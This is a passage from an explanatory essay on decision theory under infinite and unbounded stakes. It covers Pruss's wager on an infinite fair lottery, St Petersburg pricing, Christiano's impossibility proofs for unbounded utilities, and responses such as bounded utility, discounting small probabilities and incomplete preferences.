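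The second step needs more support, because Lin would already make purchases that nearly always lose, such as a St Petersburg ticket for a million dollars. Pruss (2022), in *Dominance and countably infinite fair lotteries*, gave a proof that does not involve overpaying. It assumes dominance and two rules about value. First, a wager that pays a fixed sum if some event happens, and otherwise nothing, is worth that sum times the event's probability. Second, if two wagers never both pay, holding both is worth the sum of their values.

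The proof for the wager that pays 1/*n* can start by comparing it with a wager that pays 2 dollars if one of the first thousand tickets wins and a tenth of a cent otherwise. The second wager pays more whichever ticket wins, and it is worth at most a tenth of a cent plus an infinitesimal, so Pruss's wager is worth less than that. We can replace the thousand with any larger number, so Pruss's wager is worth less than every ordinary positive sum. By dominance it is worth more than zero, so its value must be infinitesimal. But the wager pays more than that infinitesimal amount whichever ticket wins, so by dominance it must be worth more than a sure payment of its own value. This is a contradiction, so no number can be its value.

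The prizes alone don't cause the problem. If *n* is instead the flip on which a coin first lands heads, the same prizes are worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3 + … = ln 2, or about 69 cents.

### Ticket *n* pays *n* dollars

With the prizes reversed, so that ticket *n* pays *n* dollars, the wager still has no fair price. If Lin pays a million dollars for it, she loses money only if one of the first 999,999 tickets wins, which has probability zero. At any finite price, she makes a profit with probability one. But the winning number is always finite, so she would certainly regret giving up something worth more than every finite sum.

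A buyer who pays a million dollars for a St Petersburg ticket nearly always loses money, and only someone with Lin's unusual attitude to money and risk would call the ticket a bargain. In the infinite fair lottery, the payout exceeds any given sum with probability one, so a very cautious person would also buy at that price, and so would someone who bids the median payout.

Lotteries with finitely many tickets give both wagers ordinary prices:

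| Number of tickets | Value if ticket *n* pays 1/*n* dollars | Value if ticket *n* pays *n* dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.29 | $5.50 |
| 1,000 | $0.0075 | $500.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.000014 | $500,000.50 |

As the lottery grows, the first wager's value shrinks towards zero and the second's rises without bound. Neither zero nor infinity is a fair price in the infinite lottery, since the first wager always pays more than zero and the second always pays a finite sum.

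A ceiling on utility does not give this wager a fair price. If a person's utility for *x* dollars is 1 − 1/*x*, the *n*-dollar wager gives them a utility of 1 − 1/*n* when ticket *n* wins. For any margin, only finitely many tickets give a utility more than that margin below 1. The expected utility is therefore 1, and no sum of money has a utility of 1. The earlier proof that a ceiling gives every such game a price relied on countable additivity. Without it, the average of numbers that are all below 1 can equal 1.

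The lottery also revives the simplest two-envelope puzzle. In *Countable Additivity*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, one envelope holds *n* dollars, where *n* is the winning number, and the other holds twice as much. If the player finds an even sum, swapping is equally likely to double or halve it, which was the assumption that failed in the ordinary puzzle. If the sum is odd, swapping is sure to double it. The player therefore has reason to swap whatever the sum.

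### Denying that the lottery is possible

Pruss prefers to avoid the problem by rejecting infinite fair lotteries. He already defended causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes, and he counts the wager as another argument for it.

A less metaphysical objection is that any real process for picking a whole number would favour the low ones. Bartha replies that this objection concerns physical chance. A person who doesn't know how the winner will be picked may still have no reason to think one ticket more likely than another.

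The mathematician Lester Dubins found a more serious problem with such beliefs. A screen is about to show a number, which is equally likely to come from the fair lottery or from coin flips that produce *n* with probability 1/2^n. If the screen shows 20, the number came from the coin with probability one, because the coin produces 20 about once in a million tries and the fair lottery produces it with probability zero. The same is true of every other number. Before looking, the observer thinks the two sources are equally likely, but knows that any number will make them certain it came from the coin.

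A bet that pays a dollar if the number came from the fair lottery is therefore worth 50 cents before the number appears on the screen and nothing afterwards, whatever the number is. The observer prefers the bet to a sure 40 cents now, but will prefer the 40 cents after seeing any number. This violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle with a prize of one dollar, whereas Lin needed unlimited prizes.

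De Finetti knew of Dubins's example and thought such surprises seem paradoxical only until people get used to them. The philosopher Colin Howson changed his mind about it. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), he held that de Finetti had compelling reasons to reject countable additivity and that the example was no paradox. *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), published after Howson's death, treats it as a real inconsistency. His remedy is a rule weaker than countable additivity. Under this rule, if each statement on an infinite list has probability one, so does the claim that they are all true. In the fair lottery, "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on each have probability one, but they cannot all be true, so the rule rules out the lottery.

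In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran reaches a similar verdict by comparing the fair lottery with the coin. Every number has a better chance with the coin, since 1/2^n is greater than zero and greater than any infinitesimal. Every ticket-holder would therefore want to switch to the coin, although each lottery has just one winner. Easwaran concludes that the values assigned to the tickets in the fair lottery are not probabilities.

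The lottery also allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who thinks each ticket has no chance of winning should be glad to promise a dollar if ticket 1 wins in return for a third of a dollar, a dollar if ticket 2 wins in return for a ninth, and so on. They would collect 50 cents in total and have to pay a dollar whichever ticket wins. De Finetti responded by counting only finite sets of bets.

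Bartha suggests in reply that a dollar bet on a single ticket may have no fair price. Zero is too little, because the bet might pay, and any positive price is too much if every ticket must have the same price. Lin could still regard a bet on ticket 7 as exactly as good as a bet on ticket 8. But allowing infinitesimal prices would give the bet a fair price, much as a new coin would for the die bet, whereas no new kind of price would do so for Pruss's wager.

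A commenter on Pruss's post pointed out that people who reject the lottery may not escape the wager. Suppose Lin gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to the view that such lotteries are possible, and someone offers her Pruss's wager if they are possible and nothing if they are not. She has the same difficulty pricing that offer. Pruss replied that a fully rational person would have worked out which things are possible and would have no such doubts, but he admitted that he had no idea how the rest of us should hedge.

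### Pricing the wager at zero

Pruss suggests a price of zero for those who want to keep the lottery. Lin would then be indifferent between the wager and nothing, even though the wager pays more whichever ticket wins, so she would have to give up dominance.

To make this less shocking, Pruss compares it to a dart game that pays a dollar if the dart hits the exact centre of the board and nothing otherwise. The probability of hitting a single point is zero, so it seems reasonable to say there is no reason to play. The comparison is imperfect because the dart player almost always gets nothing, while the holder of his wager always gets something. Refusing to play darts breaks only the stronger form of dominance, which also covers options that are never worse and sometimes better.

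Pruss proposes the general principle that a game is worth nothing if it never has a negative outcome and, for every positive sum, is nearly certain to pay less than that sum. He says that someone who turns down the wager loses something, but probably very little. Under this principle, however, the wager is still worth nothing if the prizes are a million times larger. Ticket *n* then pays a million dollars divided by *n*, so any of the first million tickets pays at least a dollar.

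He was less sure by the autumn. In *Must we accept free stuff?*, Pruss (2022) asks whether it could be rational to refuse the original wager as a gift. Refusing a gift of known value seems irrational, however small it is. But this gift has an expected value of zero, and for any positive amount, the probability of getting less than that amount is one. Pruss could not decide, and he gave the example little weight because he doubts that fair infinite lotteries are possible.

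He had another reason to distrust dominance. Pruss, in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, considers a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, positive and negative. A wager might pay *n*/(1 + *n*) dollars if a positive number *n* wins and cost the same amount if −*n* wins. So 3 pays 75 cents and −3 costs 75 cents. If each ticket instead gets the payoff of the next number up, ticket 3 pays 80 cents and ticket −3 costs only 67. The new wager is better whichever ticket wins, but if the lottery is fair, moving the payoffs by one place should make no difference.

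With more advanced mathematics, he builds a similar pair of wagers on a fair spinner, so the conflict does not depend on infinite lotteries. As one remedy, he suggests applying dominance only to wagers that somebody could carry out.

Dominance can also fail outside his examples. Savage's axioms guarantee only finite additivity, and Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, notes that people who follow them can be indifferent between two acts even when one has a better outcome in every possible case.

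### Accepting it free and refusing to pay

IanS, a reader of the February post, asked why it matters that no sum is exactly as good as the wager. On this view, Lin should accept the wager at a price of zero or less and refuse it at any positive price, so she knows what to do with every offer. This rule respects dominance, at least against a sure sum. The dollar-a-flip game had a similar place in Goodsell's ranking.

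Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, had already worked out a theory that supports this advice. He thought it clearly wrong that standard expected utility gives one ticket and a thousand tickets the same value, zero. His rule compares two options by their expected value in finite versions of the lottery, where each of the *N* tickets has a probability of 1/*N*. One option is better in the full lottery if, for some fixed positive number *k* and some finite set of tickets, it is ahead by at least *k*/*N* in every finite version that includes those tickets.

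This rule ranks Pruss's wager above nothing, because any cut-down lottery of *N* tickets that includes ticket 1 gives it an expected value of at least 1/*N* dollars. It ranks the wager below a sure cent, because with a thousand tickets the expected value is at most three quarters of a cent, and with more tickets the maximum is lower still. The wager ranks below every other sure positive sum for the same reason. The rule also ranks it above a bet that pays a dollar if any of the first million tickets wins, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes a million.

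This means giving up the continuity axiom, because no mixture of a dollar and nothing is exactly as good as Pruss's wager. Vallentyne had the same difficulty comparing one ticket, two tickets and all of them: "Zero is too small, and any positive real number is too large". He saw little reason to think that rationality requires continuity. He also had to reject the idea that moving infinitely many prizes to equally likely tickets makes no difference, so he would say that Pruss's shifted wager is better.

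Pruss's *Hyperreal expected value* (2022) sketches a way to give the wager a value. The values of wagers come from a larger number system than the values of prizes, and no prize can be worth one of the added numbers. Dominance then causes no contradiction, because there is no sure payment of the wager's own value to compare it with. Pruss offers the same solution for the St Petersburg game and calls it "not entirely satisfactory". Like the exotic numbers that Russell and Isaacs considered, the new numbers cannot serve as prices.

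He replied to IanS that a price need not be a sum of money. A second copy of the wager, played with a separate lottery, seems a fair exchange for the first until Lin learns one of the results. If she learns that the first copy has paid 2 cents, on ticket 50, she is glad to have it, because the second copy's winning number is nearly certain to be higher than 50 and so to pay less. She would feel the same whatever the first copy paid, and if she learned the second copy's result instead, she would rather have that one. With two St Petersburg tickets, by contrast, any result she learned would be a disappointment.

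Pruss (2015) credits Bartha with an earlier example of how odd these expectations are. Someone draws a hundred tickets from the fair lottery, one after another. After each draw, they are nearly certain that the next number will be higher, although a hundred random tickets have almost no chance of coming out in rising order.

The conflict harms Lin less here than in Long Beach, where she lost a 50-dollar fare whatever she learned. With Pruss's wager, any fixed fare or bonus, even a hundredth of a cent, is nearly certain to be more than either copy pays, so news about one copy will hardly ever change her mind about a trade involving a fixed sum. But her preferences between the two bare copies still reverse. Vallentyne's rule avoids a contradiction by not ranking the copies, since we can always add outcomes that favour either one. He doubted that any plausible complete ranking exists once we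 take such small differences seriously, and IanS eventually made the same suggestion for two St Petersburg tickets.

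## 2021 to 2026: which assumption to give up

Pruss could answer his wager by denying that anyone could run an infinite fair lottery. The St Petersburg game needs only a fair coin, so anyone who wants to avoid its consequences has to give up a different assumption. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, derived a contradiction from only three assumptions in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

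### Christiano's proof

The assumptions are these:

- Nobody prefers A to B and also prefers B to A.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that Russell and Isaacs illustrated with outings.
- If two mixtures use the same probabilities, and every part of one is better than the matching part of the other, the first mixture is better.

The third rule, dominance over mixtures, is a weaker form of Countable Independence, since it applies only when every part is better.

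For Lin, the outcomes can be sums of money, with nothing as the baseline and prizes of 1, 3, 7, 15 dollars and so on, each a dollar more than twice the last. An even chance of 3 dollars or nothing is worth 1.50 to her, so she prefers it to a sure dollar. Suppose a lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, 1 dollar with probability 1/4, 3 dollars with probability 1/8, and so on. The table gives two descriptions of this lottery.

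| Probability of this row | First description | Second description | Second is better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | even chance of $1 or nothing | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | $1 | even chance of $3 or nothing | $0.50 |
| 1/8 | $3 | even chance of $7 or nothing | $0.50 |
| 1/16 | $7 | even chance of $15 or nothing | $0.50 |

Lin prefers the second description in every row, so by dominance over mixtures she prefers the second mixture to the first. But the two mixtures are the same lottery. In the second description, 1 dollar can come only from the top row, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Three dollars can come only from the next row, with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on down the table. The chance of winning nothing is half of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1/2. These are the odds in the first description. Lin therefore prefers the lottery to itself, which violates the first assumption.

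Russell and Isaacs had also found a prospect better than itself, but they started from a game that beats all its prizes. Christiano skips that step and assumes neither completeness nor transitivity (the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). The factor of two is not essential either, because a different mixture gives the same result even if each outcome is only 0.00001 per cent better than the last.

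### What the follow-up adds

Someone could escape the proof by treating all gambles with infinite expected value as equally good, because improving every row of the table would then leave the whole lottery no better. Christiano's follow-up post of 9 February 2022 blocks this with the other part of Countable Independence, that replacing parts of a mixture with parts at least as good never makes the mixture worse. It also assumes transitivity and a rule about finite mixtures, that a gamble between a better and a worse option ranks strictly between the two.

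A commenter explained the idea with two St Petersburg tickets. Lin sees what the first has paid and may exchange the winnings for a half chance of getting the second. She accepts whatever the sum, because a half chance of a ticket is worth more to her than any finite amount. By the usual reasoning, if she would accept the exchange whatever she learns, it is at least as good overall, so a half chance of a ticket is at least as good as a whole ticket. But under the rule about finite mixtures, the whole ticket is strictly better.

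The other result in the follow-up concerns people for whom there is no limit to how good or how bad things can get. It assumes only transitivity and a rule about sure outcomes. The rule is that if every part of a mixture is at least as good as some sure outcome, so is the mixture, and likewise if every part is at most as good. Lin now plays a game of gains and losses with the same coin. She wins 1 dollar if the first heads comes on flip 1, loses 2 on flip 2, wins 7 on flip 3, loses 14 on flip 4, wins 31 on flip 5, and so on.

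Pair flip 1 with flip 2, flip 3 with flip 4, and so on. The earlier flip in each pair is twice as likely to end the game, so the pairs are worth

2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0,  2/3 × 7 − 1/3 × 14 = 0,  …

Every part is worth nothing, so the game is no better than nothing. But if we set flip 1 aside and pair flip 2 with flip 3, flip 4 with flip 5, and so on, we get

−2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 7 = 1,  −2/3 × 14 + 1/3 × 31 = 1,  …

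Flip 1 also pays a dollar, so every part of the game is worth a dollar and the whole game is at least as good as a dollar. Someone who holds both views cannot consistently prefer a dollar to nothing.

### Why the problem spreads

Leaving the St Petersburg game unpriced affects other choices too, because any option with some chance of leading to the game has no fair price either. Suppose a ticket gives Lin a one-in-a-million chance of a St Petersburg game and otherwise pays 5 dollars. A one-in-a-million chance of the billion-flip version is worth 1,000 dollars to her, and longer versions make the chance worth as much as we like. The ticket is therefore worth more than any finite sum. But it can pay only finite sums, so an infinite price is too high. The same argument works for every probability above zero.

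Christiano points out that someone who believes in unlimited utilities should give some positive probability to meeting such a game whatever they do, so none of their options would have a finite expected value. Lin might still be able to choose between cake and ice cream for dinner if buying either carried exactly the same chance of meeting the game, because the chances might cancel, as Beckstead and Thomas suggest for infinite payoffs. But if buying cake raised the chance by one in a trillion, she would have to choose cake, however much she disliked it.

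Peter de Blanc had shown in 2007 that this can happen without anyone offering a game. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent chooses a whole number, and an unknown environment returns another, which determines the agent's utility. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule (one a computer program could carry out) that fits what it has seen so far. The probabilities may shrink down a list of the rules, but each must stay above a positive limit that a program could calculate for that rule.

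For a given input the agent has not tried, B(*x*) is the largest output that any of the first *x* programs on the list returns. B is not computable, and De Blanc proves that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so probabilities that shrink at a computable rate cannot offset its growth. For each program that sets a new record, there is a rule that agrees with everything the agent has seen and returns an output for the untried input with utility at least as large as the record. For infinitely many of these rules, probability times utility is 1 or more in size. A series with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge, so the untried input has no expected utility.

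So under such probabilities, a computable utility function has convergent expectations only if it is bounded. The theorem doesn't apply to a person whose probabilities fall quickly enough as the stakes rise, but then no program could calculate positive lower limits for all of those probabilities.

Christiano wrote in a comment that practical difficulties like these had put him off unbounded utility before any impossibility proof did. He had tried to work out how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, assuming that value is proportional to population, and could not get coherent answers.

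### A ceiling, and the devil's offers

Christiano thinks the easiest way to avoid the problem is to say that utility is bounded. He adds that this is a claim about what people want, so a theorist may not be free to make it.

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to examine the drawbacks of making it. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a tenth of a per cent. Each offer looks excellent. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and its owner dies almost at once.

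Beckstead and Thomas call anyone who takes every offer reckless. Such a person would give up any certain good outcome for any chance above zero, however small, if the prize were large enough. Anyone who would refuse an offer however large the prize is timid. The only other choice is to give up transitivity, and so to approve each exchange but not the whole series.

A person with a ceiling on utility is timid. Suppose *x* extra years have a utility of *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1. This person takes the first three offers and then holds a 99.7 per cent chance of a thousand years. They refuse the fourth, a 99.6 per cent chance of ten thousand years. A higher ceiling only delays the refusal to a later offer.

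A ceiling also makes the value of helping people depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If the universe is already close to the ceiling because life has gone very well in other galaxies, then lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) similarly objects that people who refuse gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff must let their rankings depend on remote events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

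A ceiling on utility doesn't get rid of long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was just as good. One policy would help everyone alive a little if the historians are right. Another would help a few people, but only if an unlikely conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. If the past was good, total value is already near the ceiling and helping everyone adds next to nothing, so a timid person may choose the policy that will almost certainly help nobody.

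*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) makes the same point about small changes in risk. Suppose the person who gives *x* dollars a utility of 1 − 1/*x* will receive a billion dollars unless a one-in-a-million accident leaves them with one dollar. Doubling whatever they receive would raise their expected utility by about 0.0000005, while cutting the risk of the accident to four in ten million would raise it by 0.0000006. So they would turn down an almost certain extra billion dollars to reduce a risk that was already tiny.

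A ceiling on utility creates a further problem for moral theories. When a reader suggested that a utilitarian could adopt a bounded utility function, the reply in the comments on *utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* was that this removes the support for utilitarianism. The best arguments for utilitarianism assume that everyone counts equally and that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to it. A ceiling violates at least one of these assumptions.

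Some people accept recklessness instead. Most writers now call it fanaticism, as does the survey *Tiny probabilities of great value*. The blog post *Why I'm a fanatic* attributes the St Petersburg puzzles to the mathematics of infinity and denies that they count against fanaticism in particular. But Beckstead and Thomas construct such a game from recklessness alone. Given any payoff, a reckless person would rather have a half chance of some larger one, would rather still have a quarter chance of an even larger one, and so on. A game that offers all these payoffs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is better than every prize it can pay. Views with a ceiling allow no such game, so the problem does count against fanaticism in particular, although avoiding it has serious drawbacks.

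### Ignoring the long runs

In 2019 Bradley Monton revived Nicolaus Bernoulli's suggestion that we treat very small probabilities as zero, and named it Nicolausian discounting. If we ignore every probability below 1 in 1,000, only the first nine outcomes of the St Petersburg game count, because the ninth flip ends the game with probability 1/512 and the tenth with probability 1/1,024. Each of the nine outcomes adds 1 dollar to the expected value, so the ticket is worth 9 dollars.

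That price depends on how we divide the outcomes. If somebody draws one of a thousand numbered cards before the game starts, and we count each combination of card and number of flips separately, even the most likely combination has a probability of 1 in 2,000. We would then ignore every outcome, and the ticket would be worth nothing. If we instead treat "ten flips or more" as one outcome, it has a probability of 1 in 512, and we have to include the prizes we meant to leave out.

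Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring extreme payoffs. We drop a prize if the chance of doing at least that well is 1 in 1,000 or less, and drop a bad result if the chance of doing at least that badly is equally small. Drawing cards does not change these chances. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning 1,024 dollars or more is 1/512, and the chance of winning 2,048 or more is 1/1,024. Only the first ten prizes therefore count, and the ticket is worth 10 dollars. If we reduce the larger prizes to 1,024 dollars instead of dropping them, the ticket is worth 11.

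A rule that completely ignores the tail violates dominance, because improving only the largest prizes would not make the ticket better. Beckstead and Thomas therefore use the tail to break ties. On the simplest calculation, the ticket is then better than a sure 10 dollars, because its tail is worth something, but worse than any larger sum, so it still has no exact fair price.

The repaired rule also behaves strangely near its threshold. Saving a vast number of people with a probability just below the threshold is never better than saving one person with a probability just above it. The rule also does not restrain fanaticism in the middle of the range. Cutting the probability of a disaster from 50 per cent to very slightly less does not affect the tails, so the rule counts the tiny change in full.

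Tarsney shows that people who discount small changes in probability wherever they occur will have preferences that form a cycle. Suppose one of a thousand numbered tickets will be drawn, and a person always prefers a sure extra dollar to avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large loss.

| Option | Tickets that pay the smaller sum | Smaller sum | Larger sum, on all other tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
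| 0 | none | – | $1,001 |
| 1 | ticket 1 | $1 | $1,002 |
| 2 | tickets 1 and 2 | $2 | $1,003 |
| 3 | tickets 1 to 3 | $3 | $1,004 |
| 1,000 | all | $1,000 | – |

Each move to the next option adds a dollar on 999 tickets and takes away 1,000 dollars on the other one. The person starts with a certain 1,001 dollars, makes every move and ends up with a certain 1,000. Unless they take some one-in-a-thousand losses into account, their preferences form a cycle.

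Tarsney allows that a cycle is possible. Someone who ignores only differences in probability below one in 10^15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete one, so they would be hard to exploit. But such a small threshold brings back much of the fanaticism that discounting was meant to prevent, and the ticket's price rises by about a dollar each time the threshold halves.

### Giving up dominance over mixtures

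Other philosophers keep unlimited utility and drop the rule that improving every part of a mixture improves the whole. They instead keep stochastic dominance, which compares gambles only by the odds of each outcome. Under this rule, the two descriptions in Christiano's table are equally good because their odds are the same, even though the second looks better in every row.

Goodsell's consistency proof, described earlier, shows that this position can avoid contradiction. Lin's flip-by-flip dominance also still holds, since it follows from stochastic dominance. Goodsell therefore thinks Arntzenius and colleagues would have gone too far if they had meant that every kind of dominance fails in infinite cases.

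Under Goodsell's method of capping every gain and loss, the game of gains and losses is worth about 58 cents with a cap of 7 dollars, 29 cents with a cap of 14, 65 cents with 31 and 32 cents with 62. As the cap rises, the value keeps swinging between roughly a third and two thirds of a dollar. Because the value is above zero and below a dollar at every cap, the game is better than nothing and worse than a dollar. It remains hard to accept that we can nevertheless divide the game into parts that are each worth exactly nothing, or into parts that are each worth exactly a dollar.

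Christiano grew more sympathetic to violations of dominance after posting his first proof, but he found it even stranger that a mixture could fail to be as good as some outcome when each of its parts was exactly as good as that outcome. Defenders can answer that no one receives "a part". We choose which pairs to form, and if a rule gives two answers for one game, they can't both be right. I think this is a good reply to the proof, but it doesn't address Lin's sure losses on the way to Long Beach.

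A commenter on Christiano's post suggested giving up less, by keeping the countable principle except for gambles that are better than all their possible results. Christiano replied that this exemption is not enough if there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be, because much weaker rules then lead to a contradiction in the game of gains and losses.

*Evaluating the Infinite* also belongs to this group. It values the St Petersburg gamble at log₂ ω, where ω is an infinite hyperreal number, which amounts to adding one unit for every doubling of the prize up to ω. The paper states that its approach violates the continuity axiom. By Christiano's proof, it must also violate dominance over mixtures, as must any theory that allows unlimited utilities and ranks all such lotteries without contradiction.

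Stochastic dominance alone puts few limits on the ticket's price. The ticket always pays at least 2 dollars and sometimes more, so it dominates a sure 2 dollars. It does not dominate a sure 2.01 dollars, because half of the time it pays only 2. Lin refuses to sell at a million dollars because of her attitudes to money and to finite gambles. Someone who keeps only stochastic dominance could sell at 3 dollars.

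### Leaving some tickets unranked

Christiano's first proof does not use completeness, so giving up completeness does not avoid the proof's conclusion. It does help with comparisons that seem to have no good answer, such as the one between two St Petersburg tickets on different coins. If Lin neither ranks one ticket above the other nor considers them equally good, the argument in the theorem about three tickets fails, because it derives a contradiction from their equality.

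Goodsell gives a further reason why Lin cannot take this position and keep the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose one ticket uses a silver coin and the other a copper one, and we group the outcomes by how many flips the slower coin takes to land heads. If it takes three, each ticket pays 2, 4 or 8 dollars, and the odds are the same for both. These are finite gambles, so Lin considers them equally good. The same is true for any other number of flips. By the principle, the two tickets are then equally good overall, so she cannot leave them unranked.

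Christiano objects that people who refuse to compare infinitely good prospects will have no reason to want a dollar more in every possible case, or to want all the good results to become twice as likely. This is a fair objection to refusing every comparison, but it does not apply to someone who uses Colyvan's rule, which still ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game when both use the same coin.

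Tarsney uses incomplete preferences to answer the argument from the chain of a thousand trades. The trader starts with 1,001 dollars and has no preference among the options, except that she prefers 1,001 dollars to 1,000. Each time she trades, she commits herself to ranking the new option at least as high as the old one. After 999 trades, she ranks the option she holds at least as high as 1,001 dollars, and so above a sure 1,000. She refuses the last trade and avoids the certain loss.

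With complete and transitive preferences she would have no such freedom. Since 1,001 dollars is better than 1,000, at some step in the chain she would have to prefer her current option to the next one, and at that step a one-in-a-thousand chance would outweigh a sure gain. A longer chain gives the same result for any smaller chance. Tarsney is inclined to reject completeness for this reason, and recommends preferences that are neither fanatical nor firmly opposed to fanaticism.

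The drawback is that what the trader should do depends on the trades she has already made, so two people with the same options and tastes can rightly choose differently. Tarsney accepts that it may be unreasonable to keep trading for as long as consistency permits, but does not find it obviously irrational. Incomplete preferences also do not give the St Petersburg ticket a fair price, for the reason given in the argument about Lin's price.

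### Refusing some gambles a place in the ranking

Several commenters on Christiano's post objected to an assumption he had not listed among the three, that a person must have preferences over every possible lottery. They argued that an unbounded utility function causes no trouble as long as very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough for every expected value to be finite.

Lin could follow this advice by ranking only gambles whose gains and losses have a finite expected size. This rule allows the dollar-a-flip game but excludes the St Petersburg game. Any finite mixture of qualifying gambles also qualifies, which is all that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require. An infinite mixture may not. Sure prizes of 2, 4, 8 dollars and so on all qualify, but mixing them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces the St Petersburg game.

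A stricter version allows only gambles with finitely many outcomes. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) calls a gamble bounded if its payoffs all lie between −*n* and *n* for some whole number *n*, and every gamble with finitely many outcomes meets this definition. Each gamble Lin faced would then be bounded, even though her utility was not. Christiano doubted that people can keep to gambles with finitely many outcomes. If a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, the parents already face infinitely many outcomes, because they shape how the child will decide.

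The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a restriction of this kind in 1965 with the old objection that nobody could honestly offer the St Petersburg game. Goodsell answers that the offer need not be trustworthy, as long as the chance of being paid falls slowly enough as the prize grows. If the chance that the bank honours a prize of 2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars is 1/*n*, the contributions to the expected value are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum still grows without limit. If the chance is 1/*n*², the sum is about $1.64, which gives Lin a fair price. Whether her gambles qualify therefore depends on how fast her trust declines, which decision theory does not determine.

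Frank Hong and Martin Smith try to settle the question by arguing that whatever a person knows has probability one, and that people know limits on how well any option could turn out. Before the game starts, Lin plausibly knows that the coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row, so she should give such a run probability zero. Goodsell replies that seeing heads on the third flip would still make Lin surer that the run won't happen, which is hard to explain if she was already certain.

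His other reply uses a dartboard divided into infinitely many regions, each with some positive chance of being hit. A gamble could pay one dollar divided by the chance of hitting the region where the dart lands. Each region then adds one dollar to the expected value, as each flip does in the St Petersburg game. To rule this out, Hong and Smith would have to show that nobody could be offered such a gamble, and knowing roughly where a dart will land gives no reason to think so.

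Other commenters proposed putting the restriction in a person's probabilities, so that a hypothesis is less likely the more is at stake in it. This would prevent the divergence that de Blanc proved, but it would mean giving up his condition on probabilities. Christiano saw little appeal in penalising a hypothesis merely because it involves 3^^^3 happy people, a number far too large to write out. He thought that if one decision could affect that many people, there might equally be that many people making ordinary decisions of their own.

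For someone determined to keep unlimited utility, Christiano preferred a more drastic option: to stop describing uncertainty with probabilities and look for another way to compare uncertain situations, though he had no replacement to offer. One commenter, who favours hyperreal utilities for comparing infinite universes, agreed that these don't help with St Petersburg lotteries, but said they would feel nihilistic about decisions under uncertainty if they abandoned probability.
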